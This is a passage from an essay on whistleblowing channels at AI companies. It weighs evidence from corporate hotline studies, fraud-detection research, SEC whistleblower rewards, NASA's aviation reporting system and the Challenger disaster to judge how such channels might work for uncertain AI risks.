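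Those figures are old and leave out settlements, which may include some of the strongest claims. Some of the claims were surely weak as well. But the lesson seems relevant to SB 53, because a company's lawyers could dispute whether a whistleblower meets the law's definition of a covered employee, or whether the danger she reported meets its definition of a catastrophic risk, before anyone considers why the company fired her.

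### What AI company staff think of their channels

Good survey evidence is scarce. Every respondent to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey doubted the government's ability to handle a report, but this finding was not about the companies' own hotlines. People who answer a campaign group's survey may also be more worried than their colleagues.

No public survey appears to show what share of staff at each company could name its reporting channel or would use it. Companies could easily find out through anonymous surveys, which the EU's Code of Practice already suggests as a sign of a healthy risk culture. Publishing the results would reveal no trade secrets.

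There is some indirect evidence, but it is mixed. In July 2026, more than a thousand staff of leading AI companies were willing to criticise the industry's direction publicly by signing an open letter that called for slower development of the most advanced AI. But signing a letter about general policy with a thousand colleagues is much safer than reporting that one's own manager ignored a test result. The three researchers' claim that their former colleagues are afraid to speak is more directly relevant, but the researchers have an obvious interest in making it.

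### What hotline records show

Other industries have had hotlines for decades. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed more than a million hotline reports from employees of US listed companies. The data came from NAVEX, which also supplies Anthropic's reporting tool.

Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports tended to have less legal trouble. In a 2018 summary of their results, they reported that companies whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the following three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

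The likely explanation is that every company has problems, and those that hear about them early can fix them before anyone sues. But the study compares companies that differ in other ways. Well-run firms may encourage staff to report and also avoid lawsuits for unrelated reasons, so a badly run firm might gain little by buying the same software. The sample also contains only customers of one supplier. Many hotline reports concern personnel matters, such as a bullying manager.

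If an AI company's reporting channel receives no safety reports for a year, its board has more reason to ask whether staff trust the channel than to feel reassured. Outsiders can't tell whether a channel is being used, because the leading AI companies don't routinely publish how many safety concerns their channels receive.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Employees are an important source of fraud detection, but far from the only one. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous, and worked back through news reports and legal records.

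By their count, employees revealed 17% of the cases, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Auditors and the SEC, the two groups with a formal duty to watch company accounts, together revealed about as many cases as employees, who had no such duty and a lot to lose.

Among whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them into quitting or changed their responsibilities for the worse. The figure relies on their own accounts and leaves out people who stayed anonymous, who probably fared better. Some may have gone public only because they had already lost their jobs.

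Financial rewards seem to have made employees more likely to reveal fraud. Employees revealed 41% of the cases in health care, where fraud often cheats the government and a whistleblower can claim a share of what it recovers, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

The study's main weakness is that it could count only frauds that somebody exposed. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), a later paper by the same economists, estimates that about two thirds of frauds stay hidden. Nobody knows how many employees were aware of those hidden frauds and said nothing.

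### Paying people to report

Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the SEC has offered whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. They can report anonymously through a lawyer. The SEC's awards show that some tips are valuable, but not that the programme makes companies behave better.

In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards with companies that already faced whistleblower lawsuits under state laws, for which the new rewards changed less. They estimated that the likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12% to 22% more among the newly exposed companies.

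This is better evidence of cause and effect than a count of tips, but it depends on the two groups having been on similar paths before the law changed. It also relies on indirect signs of fraud, since successful fraud leaves no public record. The programme introduced rewards, anonymity and the ban on retaliation together, so it is hard to tell from the study which of them deterred anyone.

SEC figures suggest that rewards tempt staff to skip internal channels less often than companies had feared. In its 2021 annual report, the agency said that more than three quarters of the insiders who received awards had first raised the matter inside the company. Their tips led to successful cases, so they may be more conscientious than the average tipster.

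The programme also receives many tips of little use. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, more than half of them from just two people, and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. An AI regulator with a few dozen staff would struggle to review that many tips.

### From fraud to uncertain technical risks

The cases at AI companies and the research on fraud show similar patterns. Insiders often know about a problem before anyone else. Many tell their employer first, as the two OpenAI employees reportedly did before the Hugging Face break-in. People who become known as whistleblowers often say they suffered for it, and the legal remedy is slow and uncertain even when a statute exists.

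It is harder to say how much of the rest carries over. An accountant who finds a false invoice has written evidence that something has already gone wrong, while an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous is making a forecast. Two competent colleagues might disagree about the same test results, and a release without incident wouldn't prove her wrong. Managers can therefore reject her warning in good faith, which is much harder to do with a false invoice.

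Whistleblower rewards are hard to adapt to AI for a related reason. The SEC pays them out of penalties, but a disaster that doesn't happen produces no penalty. A law could offer a fixed sum for information about a broken safety rule, or a share of the fine, but neither would reward reports of dangers that break no rule. AI concerns can also be more urgent. A securities investigation can take years and still recover the money, while an engineer worried about a model may have only days before its release.

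Research on workplace safety is a little closer to the AI case. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that employees made more complaints about dangerous workplaces to the US safety regulator when state unemployment benefits rose, making job loss less costly. This suggests that fear of dismissal keeps some people from reporting physical dangers as well as fraud. But a dangerous AI capability is harder to recognise than a blocked fire exit, and unemployment benefits would matter little to a researcher who stood to lose a million dollars in unvested shares.

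Aviation has a reporting system built for uncertain risks. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to send confidential reports of near misses and hazards to NASA. NASA removes their names and has experts look for patterns. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The system has collected more than two million reports. Unlike most of the AI schemes, it gives reporters a technically expert recipient that neither employs them nor decides on punishment. But it depends on a large industry in which similar small errors recur, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier models and their worst failures may have no precedent.

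A warning can fail even when it reaches people with the expertise to understand it. On the night before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned their managers and NASA in a conference call that cold weather could stop the rockets' rubber seals from working. The engineers could not prove that the seals would fail, and their managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.
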